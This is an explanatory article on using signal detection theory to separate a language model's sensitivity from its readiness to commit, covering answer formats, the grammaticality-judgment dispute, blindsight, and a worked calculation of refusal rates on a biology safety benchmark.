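# Separating what a language model can do from how readily it commits to an answer

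## How signal detection theory separates ability from willingness to answer

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people and machines sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy patients, when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists use it to study hearing, vision and memory, and medical researchers use it to compare diagnostic tests. The theory splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells the two classes apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before giving the positive answer. People who evaluate language models need the same split, because a model's test score depends both on what the model can distinguish and on how readily it commits to an answer.

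Suppose two models, A and B, take the same yes/no test, which asks whether each of a set of statements is true. Half of them are. Model A answers "yes" to 40% of the true statements (its hit rate, H) and 5% of the false ones (its false-alarm rate, FA). Model B has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. Model A is therefore right on 40% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones, which averages to 67.5%. Model B is right on 80% and 71%, which averages to 75.5%.

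On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the two models separate true from false statements equally well, and B scores higher only because A requires more evidence before it answers "yes". The eight-point gap also depends on the mix of items. If only a tenth of the statements were true, the same response rates would give A an accuracy of 89.5% and B 71.9%.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

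Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with a walker on a foggy night who may or may not be seeing someone approach. The walker has several clues, including the sound of footsteps and a faint outline, and the theory assumes that they combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street will sometimes produce stronger evidence than a street with a person in it.

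The theory represents this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class of item. The class that deserves a "yes" is called the signal and the other is called the noise, so in the example true statements are the signal and false statements are the noise. The observer places a cut-off somewhere along the evidence scale and says "yes" to everything above it. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise curve above it. Moving the cut-off raises or lowers both rates together. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

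An evaluator can work out the relative positions of the two curves and the cut-off from the two rates by using the z-transform, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. For model A, 5% of the noise curve lies above the cut-off, so the cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations above the noise mean. 40% of the signal curve also lies above it, so the cut-off is 0.25 standard deviations above the signal mean. The two means are therefore 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 standard deviations apart. For model B, the cut-off is 0.55 standard deviations above the noise mean and 0.84 below the signal mean, so the means are again about 1.39 apart.

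That distance is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

A value of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the classes apart at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two means. The cut-off lies −z(FA) above the noise mean and the midpoint lies d′/2 above it, so subtracting one from the other gives:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

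The value of c is about 0.95 for model A and about −0.14 for model B. A positive value means the observer gives the positive response reluctantly, and a negative value means the observer gives it freely. Published values of c are comparable only if they use the same convention. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the formula above but note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c's sign. Landy measures c from the noise mean, which would give 1.64 for A and 0.55 for B.

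The table shows what happens to an observer whose d′ stays at 1.39 while the criterion moves.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, half of items true | Accuracy, a tenth of items true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 54.6% | 90.6% |
| 0.95 (model A) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| −0.14 (model B) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 75.5% | 71.9% |
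| −1.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 66.8% | 43.8% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible criterion. Every row of the table is a point on the same curve. A more sensitive observer's curve would bend closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises sensitivity across all criteria. It is 0.5 at chance, 1 for perfect discrimination, and about 0.84 for models A and B.

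Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a human counterpart to the two models, in which two people take a memory test where half the faces are old and half are new. One scores 84% and the other 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. The second person scores lower because they call half of the new faces old, along with 98% of the old ones. Wixted also warns against testing only one class of item. Someone who says "yes" to 25 old faces out of 25 may have an excellent memory or none at all, and only testing them on new faces can show which. A language-model test that contains only true statements, or only harmful requests, has the same defect.

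A negative d′ can also be informative. An exercise in WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, describes a construction worker who claims that noise at work has left him totally deaf. In a hearing test he says "yes" on 50% of the silent trials but on only 10% of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would have said "yes" equally often on both. The worker must have heard many of the sounds to deny them so consistently.

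### From radar to the psychology laboratory

The theory grew out of military engineering. *Statistical Decision Theory* traces the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. Acoustics Today (2021) describes a similar problem for radar operators, who had to judge whether a blip on a noisy screen was a dangerous plane or nothing. By the early 1950s, researchers at the University of Michigan and MIT had developed a mathematical treatment of signals in noise. Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green then brought it into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. Green and Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the classic text.

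Part of the idea dates to 1860, when, as Wixted recounts, Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation is a noisy measurement. Someone who compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will occasionally judge the lighter weight to be heavier. According to Fechner, this happens because the lighter weight felt heavier that time, not because the person was guessing.

Signal detection theory displaced the idea of a fixed sensory threshold, a level of intensity below which a person perceives nothing. If such a threshold exists and noise never crosses it, a "yes" on a trial with no signal can only be a guess, and an experimenter can correct for guessing. Suppose the observer truly detects a share p of the signals and guesses "yes" on the rest at the false-alarm rate, FA. Then the hit rate is H = p + (1 − p)FA, and p = (H − FA)/(1 − FA). This correction gives model A a score of 37% and model B 72%.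 By this measure B knows almost twice as much as A, whereas under signal detection theory there is no difference in what they know.

Both results follow from the same four response rates, so they differ only because of their assumptions. Wixted argues that every accuracy measure implies a theory, even percent correct, which researchers often choose because it looks theory-free. Researchers can test these assumptions by looking at the shape of the ROC curve. Threshold models predict curves made of straight lines, while signal detection theory predicts a smooth bend. Wixted adds that people can report many degrees of confidence, which is hard to explain if the underlying signal is either present or absent. Psychologists still disagree about which model fits particular kinds of memory. Models A and B each have only one pair of rates, which gives a single point on the curve, and either shape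 could pass through it. The claim that they are equally sensitive therefore assumes two normal curves with equal spread.

### How base rates and payoffs move the criterion

An observer's best criterion depends on the situation. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the optimal position, measured from the midpoint, as:

c(optimal) = ln β / d′

Here β is the product of two ratios. The first is the number of noise items divided by the number of signal items. The second is the benefit of being right instead of wrong on a noise item, divided by the same benefit on a signal item. Landy sets out the full reasoning. An observer should say "yes" whenever the expected gain from "yes" exceeds the expected gain from "no", which happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely under signal as under noise. With two normal curves of equal spread, the logarithm of that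 likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint between the curves, so dividing ln β by d′ gives the cut-off.

When the two classes are equally common and the payoffs are equal, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0. Model A's criterion of 0.95 would be best if β were about 3.7. That would be the case if false statements outnumbered true ones by 3.7 to 1, or if the two were equally common but a false alarm did 3.7 times as much harm as a miss. It is hard to call A's caution a defect without knowing how the model will be used.

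When signals are rare, the best criterion is much more conservative. If 1% of items are signals and the payoffs are equal, an observer with a d′ of 1.39 does best with a criterion of about 3.3. With that criterion, the observer says "yes" to fewer than one signal in 200. Airport baggage screeners face a similar situation, except that missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase. Landy points out that the payoffs therefore favor a liberal criterion, while the base rate favors a conservative one.

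Human observers respond to both influences. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of several conditions, some of which changed what participants expected to see and others what they stood to gain. The criterion shifted in every condition, but never as far as the reward-maximising position. Landy describes this shortfall as typical and gives two possible explanations. People may treat probabilities as less extreme than they are, or the noise in their perception may not follow a normal curve, in which case their criteria could be optimal.

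Rare targets raise miss rates enough to matter in practice. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. False alarms fall when targets are rare, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A more conservative criterion produces this combination of more misses and fewer false alarms, though the misses alone could suggest that screeners had become worse at seeing weapons. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* did find somewhat lower sensitivity when targets were rarer, but the change was extremely small compared with the shift in criterion. Laboratory studies may also understate the problem, since Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence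 effect*, put the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage well below 1%.

Instructions can have a similar effect. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1976 analysis of jury decisions in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. Reports of perception also depend on the criterion. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* argues that two stimuli can produce an identical experience that an observer with a liberal criterion reports as "seen" and one with a conservative criterion reports as "unseen".

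### Forced choice

A two-alternative forced-choice task can reduce the role of the criterion. Each trial presents a signal item and a noise item side by side, and the observer has to pick the signal. The observer only needs to choose the item with the stronger evidence, rather than decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes". For a language model, this could mean showing a true statement next to a false one and asking which is true.

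The expected score follows from d′ in a few steps. Put the noise mean at 0 and the signal mean at d′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and assume that the two pieces of evidence vary independently. The observer is right whenever the evidence for the signal item exceeds the evidence for the noise item, that is, whenever the difference between them is above zero. This difference has a mean of d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, and its standard deviation is therefore √2. The chance that a normal variable with that mean and spread exceeds zero is:

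proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of the z-transform and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For models A and B, 1.39/√2 is about 0.98, and Φ(0.98) is about 0.84. Both models should score about 84% on the paired version of the test, and the eight-point gap should disappear.

This is also the area under their common ROC curve. Landy proves that the two quantities are always equal, whether or not the evidence distributions are normal. The area is a sum of thin horizontal strips, one for each position of the cut-off. The length of a strip is the share of noise items below that cut-off, and its height is the share of signal items that fall exactly there. Adding up the strips gives the probability that a randomly chosen signal item has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen noise item, which is the probability of a correct choice.

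Forced-choice scores are higher than yes/no scores for the same ability, because each forced-choice trial provides two pieces of evidence. An observer with a d′ of 1.39 gets at most about 76% on an evenly mixed yes/no test and 84% on a paired forced-choice test. A model that scores 76% on the yes/no test may therefore be as good as one that scores 84% on the forced-choice test.

The format does not remove every bias. Landy notes that people often favour one of the two positions, such as the second interval in a sequence, and language models can have position preferences too. Suppose a preference for the first position adds one standard deviation to the evidence for whatever appears there. With a d′ of 1.39, the observer would be right on about 95% of trials when the signal comes first and 61% when it comes second. The average, 78%, is six points lower than it would be without the preference,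 but the difference in accuracy between the two orders reveals the bias.

### Evidence and commitment in a language model

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it either takes the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities. In a yes/no test, the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can serve as the evidence. An evaluator who sees only the replies can still calculate d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates, as psychologists do without access to what their subjects feel.

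Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the spread in human observers partly to differences between items and partly to neural noise and wandering attention. A model that always gives its most probable answer, however, will reply in much the same way each time it receives the same question, so nearly all of its spread comes from differences between items. Its d′ therefore describes the model on a particular set of items, and could be different on another set even if the model is unchanged.

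Developers can shift a model's criterion through the system prompt or post-training. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message, and telling the model there to answer "yes" only when certain is like a judge instructing a jury. Post-training is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. It can make a model more careful, more agreeable or quicker to decline. Either method might also change sensitivity, and only measurement can show whether criterion or sensitivity changed in a given case.

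Answering "yes" is one way for a model to commit itself. A model's commitment threshold is the point at which it answers, agrees, complies or acts, and the criterion c is an estimate of that threshold. These four commitments matter for evaluation, and each has its own hits and false alarms.

| Commitment | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer word, such as "yes" over "no" | "Yes" to a true statement | "Yes" to a false statement |
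| Answering rather than abstaining | Answering a question that the model would get right | Answering a question that it would get wrong |
| Complying rather than refusing | Carrying out an acceptable request | Carrying out a harmful request |
| Acting rather than waiting, as when an agent deletes a file | Acting when the situation calls for it | Acting when it does not |

A model can have a low threshold for one kind of commitment and a high threshold for another. A model with a liberal criterion for "yes" may still refuse many requests, and a model that readily answers questions may be slow to take an irreversible step. Several thresholds can also affect the score on a single test. If a model complies with 70% of the questions on a hazardous subject, attempts an answer to 90% of those and gets 84% of its attempts right, its overall score is 53%, well below its 84% accuracy when it answers.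 Forced choice addresses the threshold for saying "yes" and, by ruling out "I don't know", the threshold for attempting an answer, but the model can still refuse the question altogether.

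## Choosing the answer format

An evaluator has to choose an answer format before computing a hit rate. The format determines which commitment thresholds can affect the score. It also requires abilities beyond the one being tested, such as understanding a question about grammar or writing an answer that a grader will recognise. For example, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" to test knowledge of English syntax. There are at least five ways to check whether a model can tell them apart.

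A yes/no question would ask whether one of the sentences is good English, and a forced choice would ask which of the two is better. Lettered multiple choice extends this to several options, usually four, and the model replies with a letter. For a free answer, the evaluator might ask the model to correct the faulty sentence and then grade whatever it writes. Comparing string probabilities involves no question at all. The evaluator runs each sentence through the model, reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms:

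log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

The model passes if the correct sentence has the higher total.

| Format | Demands beyond the ability of interest | Chance level | Biases | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Understanding the question; judging an item alone | 50%, averaged over the two classes | A leaning towards "yes" or "no" | The model will meet items one at a time, as in screening |
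| Forced choice | Understanding the question; comparing two items | 50% | Position preference; clues in the wrong item | Models with different thresholds need comparing |
| Lettered multiple choice | The same, plus matching an answer to its letter | 1/m for m options, so 25% for four | Letter preference; clues in the wrong options | A program has to mark a large test |
| Free answer | Producing the whole answer in a form the grader accepts | Close to 0% | Abstention, hedging and refusal; a lenient or strict grader | The model will have to produce answers unaided |
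| String probabilities | None from a question, but the evaluator needs access to the probabilities | 50% for each pair | Length, word frequency, likely content, unusual style | The model is small or has had no post-training, and the pairs match closely |

Refusals, or an added "I don't know" option, can also affect scores in the first three formats.

### Converting scores to sensitivity

A score of 67% reflects more ability on a four-option test than on a two-option one, because the right answer has to beat three rivals instead of one. Under the same assumptions as for two options, with a mean of d′ for the right option and 0 for each wrong one, the expected score with m options is:

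proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

x is the strength of the evidence for the right option, and φ(x − d′) is the height of its curve at x. Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong option has weaker evidence than x. Raising it to the power m − 1 gives the chance that all m − 1 wrong options do, and the integral adds up the results over every x. With two options, the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), the forced-choice formula given earlier. With more than two, no simple expression gives d′ from the score, so the evaluator tries values of d′ until the formula produces the observed score.

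Suppose a model scores 67% on a four-option test. A d′ of 1 would give 55% and a d′ of 2 would give 82%, so the model's d′ is between 1 and 2. A d′ of 1.39 gives 67%, so this model is as sensitive as models A and B from the opening example.

| d′ | Yes/no, criterion at 0 | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 1.39 | 76% | 84% | 67% |
| 2.00 | 84% | 92% | 82% |

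Evaluators sometimes rescale scores instead, so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%. The rescaled scores are still not comparable across formats. A d′ of 1.39 gives a rescaled score of about 67% with two options and 56% with four.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

A dispute between two research groups shows how much results can depend on the answer format. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) put yes/no questions to three OpenAI models: the GPT-3 versions text-davinci-002 (davinci2) and text-davinci-003 (davinci3), and ChatGPT. The test had 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight phenomena such as adjective order and centre embedding (nesting one clause inside another). Each model judged every sentence ten times. Overall, the models answered "yes" 74.7% of the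 time and were right 57.2% of the time. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, but 80 human participants did so comfortably. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and insensitive to violations of grammar.

Bias and insensitivity are separate problems, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of each. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, the share of "yes" answers is (H + FA)/2 and accuracy is (H + 1 − FA)/2, where H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. Adding the two gives H = yes share + accuracy − 0.5, and subtracting accuracy from the yes share gives FA = yes share − accuracy + 0.5.

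| Model | "Yes" share | Accuracy | H | FA | d′ | c | Accuracy if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.26 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −1.30 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.69 | 59% |

The models' criteria differ widely, but their sensitivities are all low. Davinci3 has the lowest accuracy and the highest d′, although 80 sentences are too few to rank the models reliably, and pooling eight phenomena may hide differences between the phenomena. The bias lowered davinci3's accuracy by about seven points and that of the other two models by at most about two. Most of the shortfall in accuracy must therefore come from low sensitivity, meaning that these yes/no answers contained little information about grammaticality wherever the criterion lay.

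Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, since a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a counterpart to each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where human participants were right only 47.1% of the time. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. A model that answers "yes" to such a sentence may be wrong only by that study's standard.

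In their reply, Hu and colleagues also tested the bias itself. The human participants had pressed C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, while the models had answered freely. When the models were given the same C-or-N instruction, davinci3 lost its yes-bias, but its accuracy stayed near chance. We would expect roughly this result from a d′ of 0.64, because moving the criterion doesn't make a model better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the humans with the same instruction, so some language models of the time could judge single sentences well. However, the test sentences were already public by then, and the newer models may have trained on them.

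Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the comparison held humans and models to different standards. People can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart. The critics argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns of the opposite mistake of applying human standards to models without adequate justification.

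A 60% score with a cut-off and a near-perfect score on pairs can both come from the same evidence. The formula Φ(d′/√2) assumes that the evidence for the two items varies independently, but the two sentences in a matched pair share nearly all their words. If one is improbable because of its subject matter, so is the other, and the comparison cancels out what they have in common. When the evidence for the two sentences has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 2(1 − ρ), which gives:

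proportion correct = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ)))

An accuracy of 60% at the best cut-off corresponds to a d′ of about 0.51. With a correlation of 0.92, a model with that d′ would be right on about 90% of the pairs.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a theoretical reason to expect such correlations. They argue that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely its message is and on whether it expresses the message grammatically. A model might reasonably assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about men far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. Across 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, they found that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, though generally less so the more the sentences differed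 in meaning. When they pooled the English sentences, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The same models were right on about 80% of the matched pairs. If the pairs had been matched at random, the proportion correct would have equalled the AUC.

The yes/no results therefore support the conclusion that three models judged single sentences poorly when asked one particular question. They do not show that the models had failed to learn the rules, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also treats the paired results as strongly qualifying the original finding. But a proofreading tool has to spot errors without a corrected version for comparison, and a high score on matched pairs is no evidence that a model can do that.

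### Prompting against string probabilities

Hu and Levy had already compared prompts with direct measurement on six models, from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5. Their four tasks ranged from predicting the next word to choosing the better of two sentences. Direct probabilities almost always gave the best scores, and the results from prompts generally agreed with them less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Models that beat chance also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one. Signal detection theory predicts some improvement from comparing sentences even if sensitivity stays the same, so the result does not show that the models had better evidence when comparing. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the underlying knowledge.

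Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested how the demands of the answer format affect the scores of 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when a child fails a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. On number puzzles, the models either wrote out the answer or had their probabilities for the listed answers compared. On grammar, the researchers either asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. Comparing probabilities, the less demanding format in both cases, generally gave higher scores, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The advantage also shrank over the course of training in the one model they followed, so a harder format can make an ability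 seem to emerge later than it did.

Their results also include a case in which forced choice could mislead. In a set of trick arithmetic problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer, the forced-choice score depended only on whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the intuitive one. The small models slightly favoured the correct answer of the two, but they gave much more probability to other answers. They could therefore pass while being unlikely to produce the correct answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve such problems unaided would also need to let it answer freely.

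Results from more recent models have complicated the case for string probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on how stress affects meaning. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

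String probabilities gave above-chance scores for every model and beat prompting in the smaller ones. Forced-choice prompts did much better than string probabilities in Google's larger Gemma 4 models, and the 31-billion-parameter version scored 91.7% and 95.3% with two wordings of the prompt. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put words in bold or capitals without a reason, so both sentences in a pair are improbable as output, which obscures the difference between them. In a forced-choice prompt, the markings are part of the input, so the score doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write them.

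He tested this by replacing the familiar markings with random strings of symbols, which a model should be even less likely to produce. Scores from string probabilities fell further than forced-choice scores, and the number of cases in which a forced-choice prompt significantly outperformed string probabilities rose from five to twelve. This supports the explanation, although all the evidence comes from one linguistic phenomenon. Low string-probability scores can therefore underestimate what a large model can do, particularly on text that it would rarely write.

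Pasternak's yes/no prompts did worst overall, but a general bias towards "yes" cannot be the reason. He compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each sentence, and counted a pair as correct if the model favoured "yes" more for the good sentence than for the bad one. A constant bias would raise both sentences' scores equally and leave the result unchanged. The single-sentence judgments in this study must therefore have contained less usable evidence than the comparisons, although different wording might have improved them.

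### Position preferences and clues in the options

Besides the position preferences described earlier, a model may favour a particular letter, such as A, regardless of which answer it labels. On a four-option test, a model that always answers "A" scores 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and 40% if A is correct on 40% of the questions.

The usual correction is to run each item with the answers in several orders, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Suppose a model's evidence favours the right sentence by a logit margin (the difference in log probability between the two answer letters) of 0.5, and its preference for the letter A adds 2 to whichever sentence carries that letter. The model answers correctly when the right sentence is A, with a margin of 2.5, and wrongly when it is B, with a margin of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Hu and Frank averaged success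 over the two orders, which would give this model half a point. Pasternak added the margins before scoring, which would cancel the preference for A and leave a sum of 1.0, so the model would get the item right.

Adding the margins estimates sensitivity better than averaging does, provided the preference is about equally strong in both orders. In the earlier example of an observer with a d′ of 1.39 and a preference for the first position, averaging gave 78%, whereas adding the margins would restore the full 84%. Averaged success is closer to what users will experience if they see only one order, so it can be worth reporting both figures.

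With four options, the evaluator can rotate them over four runs so that each answer appears once under each letter. If only the replies are available, the evaluator can take the answer that the model chose most often. A model that always replies "A" will choose each answer once, and the tie shows that it has expressed no preference among the answers themselves. Rotation keeps the options in the same cyclic order, so it will not remove every effect of one option appearing next to another. Random orders can help with that but require more runs.

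Reordering the options does not remove clues they contain. If two of the four answers are obviously absurd, a model that knows nothing about the subject can score 50%. A score of 67% would then correspond to a d′ of only about 0.62, instead of 1.39. One way to detect such clues is to remove the question and see whether the model can still pick the right answer. When Pasternak removed the context that determined where the stress belonged, the larger models still scored slightly but significantly above chance. They did much better with the context, so clues alone cannot explain their results, but 50% was too low a baseline.

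Test writers can also make the wrong options unusually tempting. Hu and Frank suggest this may be why another group found that models did better at producing answers than at choosing between them. A low forced-choice score may then reflect how tempting the wrong options are, so free answers would be a useful check.

### Blindsight and gaps that bias cannot explain

When a model does better in forced choice than on yes/no questions, a conservative or liberal criterion is an obvious possible explanation, but research on human vision shows why an evaluator should check before accepting it. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain that first receives most visual information, and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. But when researchers make them choose between alternatives, they can often tell which way a line is tilted or when a shape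 appeared. The best-studied patient, known as GY, lost most of this area on one side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight.

Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, attributes the discrepancy to a conservative criterion. On this view, patients have weak conscious vision in the damaged area but deny seeing anything because the signal falls short of what they require for a "yes". A forced choice between two time intervals does not depend on that requirement. For example, an observer with a d′ of 1.39 and a criterion of 2 would deny seeing about 90% of the stimuli but still choose the right interval 84% of the time.

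Computing d′ separately for each task tests this account. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, confirmed that a patient's criterion differed significantly between yes/no and forced-choice detection. However, Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, report that Azzopardi and Cowey also found a difference in d′ in GY. The review *The nature of blindsight* notes that the forced-choice advantage remains after the appropriate mathematical correction. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found that two macaques with damage on one side of the brain were also more sensitive in forced choice than in yes/no detection on the affected side of their vision. Faint stimuli on the healthy side produced no such difference, so the tasks themselves are unlikely to be responsible.

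In other cases, the criterion does explain the gap. Lloyd and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of healthy volunteers, who then identified stimuli that they said they had not seen. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as temporary blindsight. Lloyd and colleagues compared d′ between the two tasks and found no real difference in sensitivity in any of three experiments. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues studied another patient, GR, who showed the usual signs of blindsight but may have had severely degraded conscious vision.

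Phillips maintains that the psychophysical evidence does not rule out conscious vision in blindsight. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that he offers alternative explanations for some studies but doubt that these hold up against several key findings taken together. They argue that awareness in some patients is clearly impaired relative to visual sensitivity, even if it has not disappeared, and that some shifts in criterion may themselves be perceptual. If d′ differs, then under the standard assumptions a change of criterion alone cannot explain the patients' responses, though the difference does not establish what they experience.

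An evaluator can run the same check on a language model. Model A scored 67.5% on the yes/no test with its cautious criterion, and should score about 84% on the paired version. If it did, the cautious criterion and the extra evidence in each pair would explain the whole gap. If it scored 95%, its forced-choice d′ would be about 2.33 instead of 1.39, and something else would have to explain the difference. The model might handle comparisons better than isolated judgments, or the two items in each pair might have a lot in common, as in the grammaticality dispute. The evidence curves might also have unequal spreads, which would make a d′ computed from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates unreliable. To test for unequal spreads, the evaluator needs yes/no results at enough criteria to trace the ROC curve, and can then compare the area under it with the forced-choice score on randomly matched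 pairs.

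## Computing sensitivity and criterion from a model's answers

An evaluator estimates d′ and c from four counts, the numbers of items in each class that did and did not receive the positive response. The calculation takes only a few lines, but judging how far to trust the result takes longer, because changing the responses to one or two items can sometimes shift d′ by more than the difference between two models.

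*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs to test how models handle biology questions. A model serving the general public should refuse the 398 prompts that ask for dangerous or potentially dangerous information and answer the other 144. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed BioTIER, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release in June 2026 and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

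### Building the table of counts

The evaluator first decides which response counts as positive and which items call for it. Here refusal is the positive response, so the high-risk prompts are the signal and the safe prompts are the noise. A hit is a refusal of a high-risk prompt, and a false alarm is a refusal of a safe one. The earlier table of commitments treated compliance as the positive response, which would give a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. Switching the positive response leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. With refusal as the positive response, a positive c means that the model is reluctant to refuse.

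The evaluator also needs a rule for classifying replies. In BioTIER, a block by the developer's safety filter counts as a refusal. Three smaller models classify most of the remaining replies by majority vote. A substantive answer with warnings still counts as an answer, but general background in place of the requested details counts as a refusal. Because filter blocks count as refusals, d′ and c describe the model together with its filters.

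SecureBio published percentages, and multiplying them by the number of prompts gives approximate counts. This assumes that "high-risk" covers all 398 prompts that a model should refuse.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk prompts | 263 (hits) | 135 (misses) | 398 |
| Safe prompts | 1.4 (false alarms) | 142.6 (correct answers) | 144 |

The counts can be fractions because Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results. A model that refuses one safe prompt every time and another four times out of ten would have 1.4 false alarms.

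### Correcting extreme rates and computing the two measures

The z-transform of 0 or 1 is infinite, so d′ has no finite value if a model refuses every high-risk prompt or no safe ones. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, and therefore 1 to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (signal items + 1)

FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (noise items + 1)

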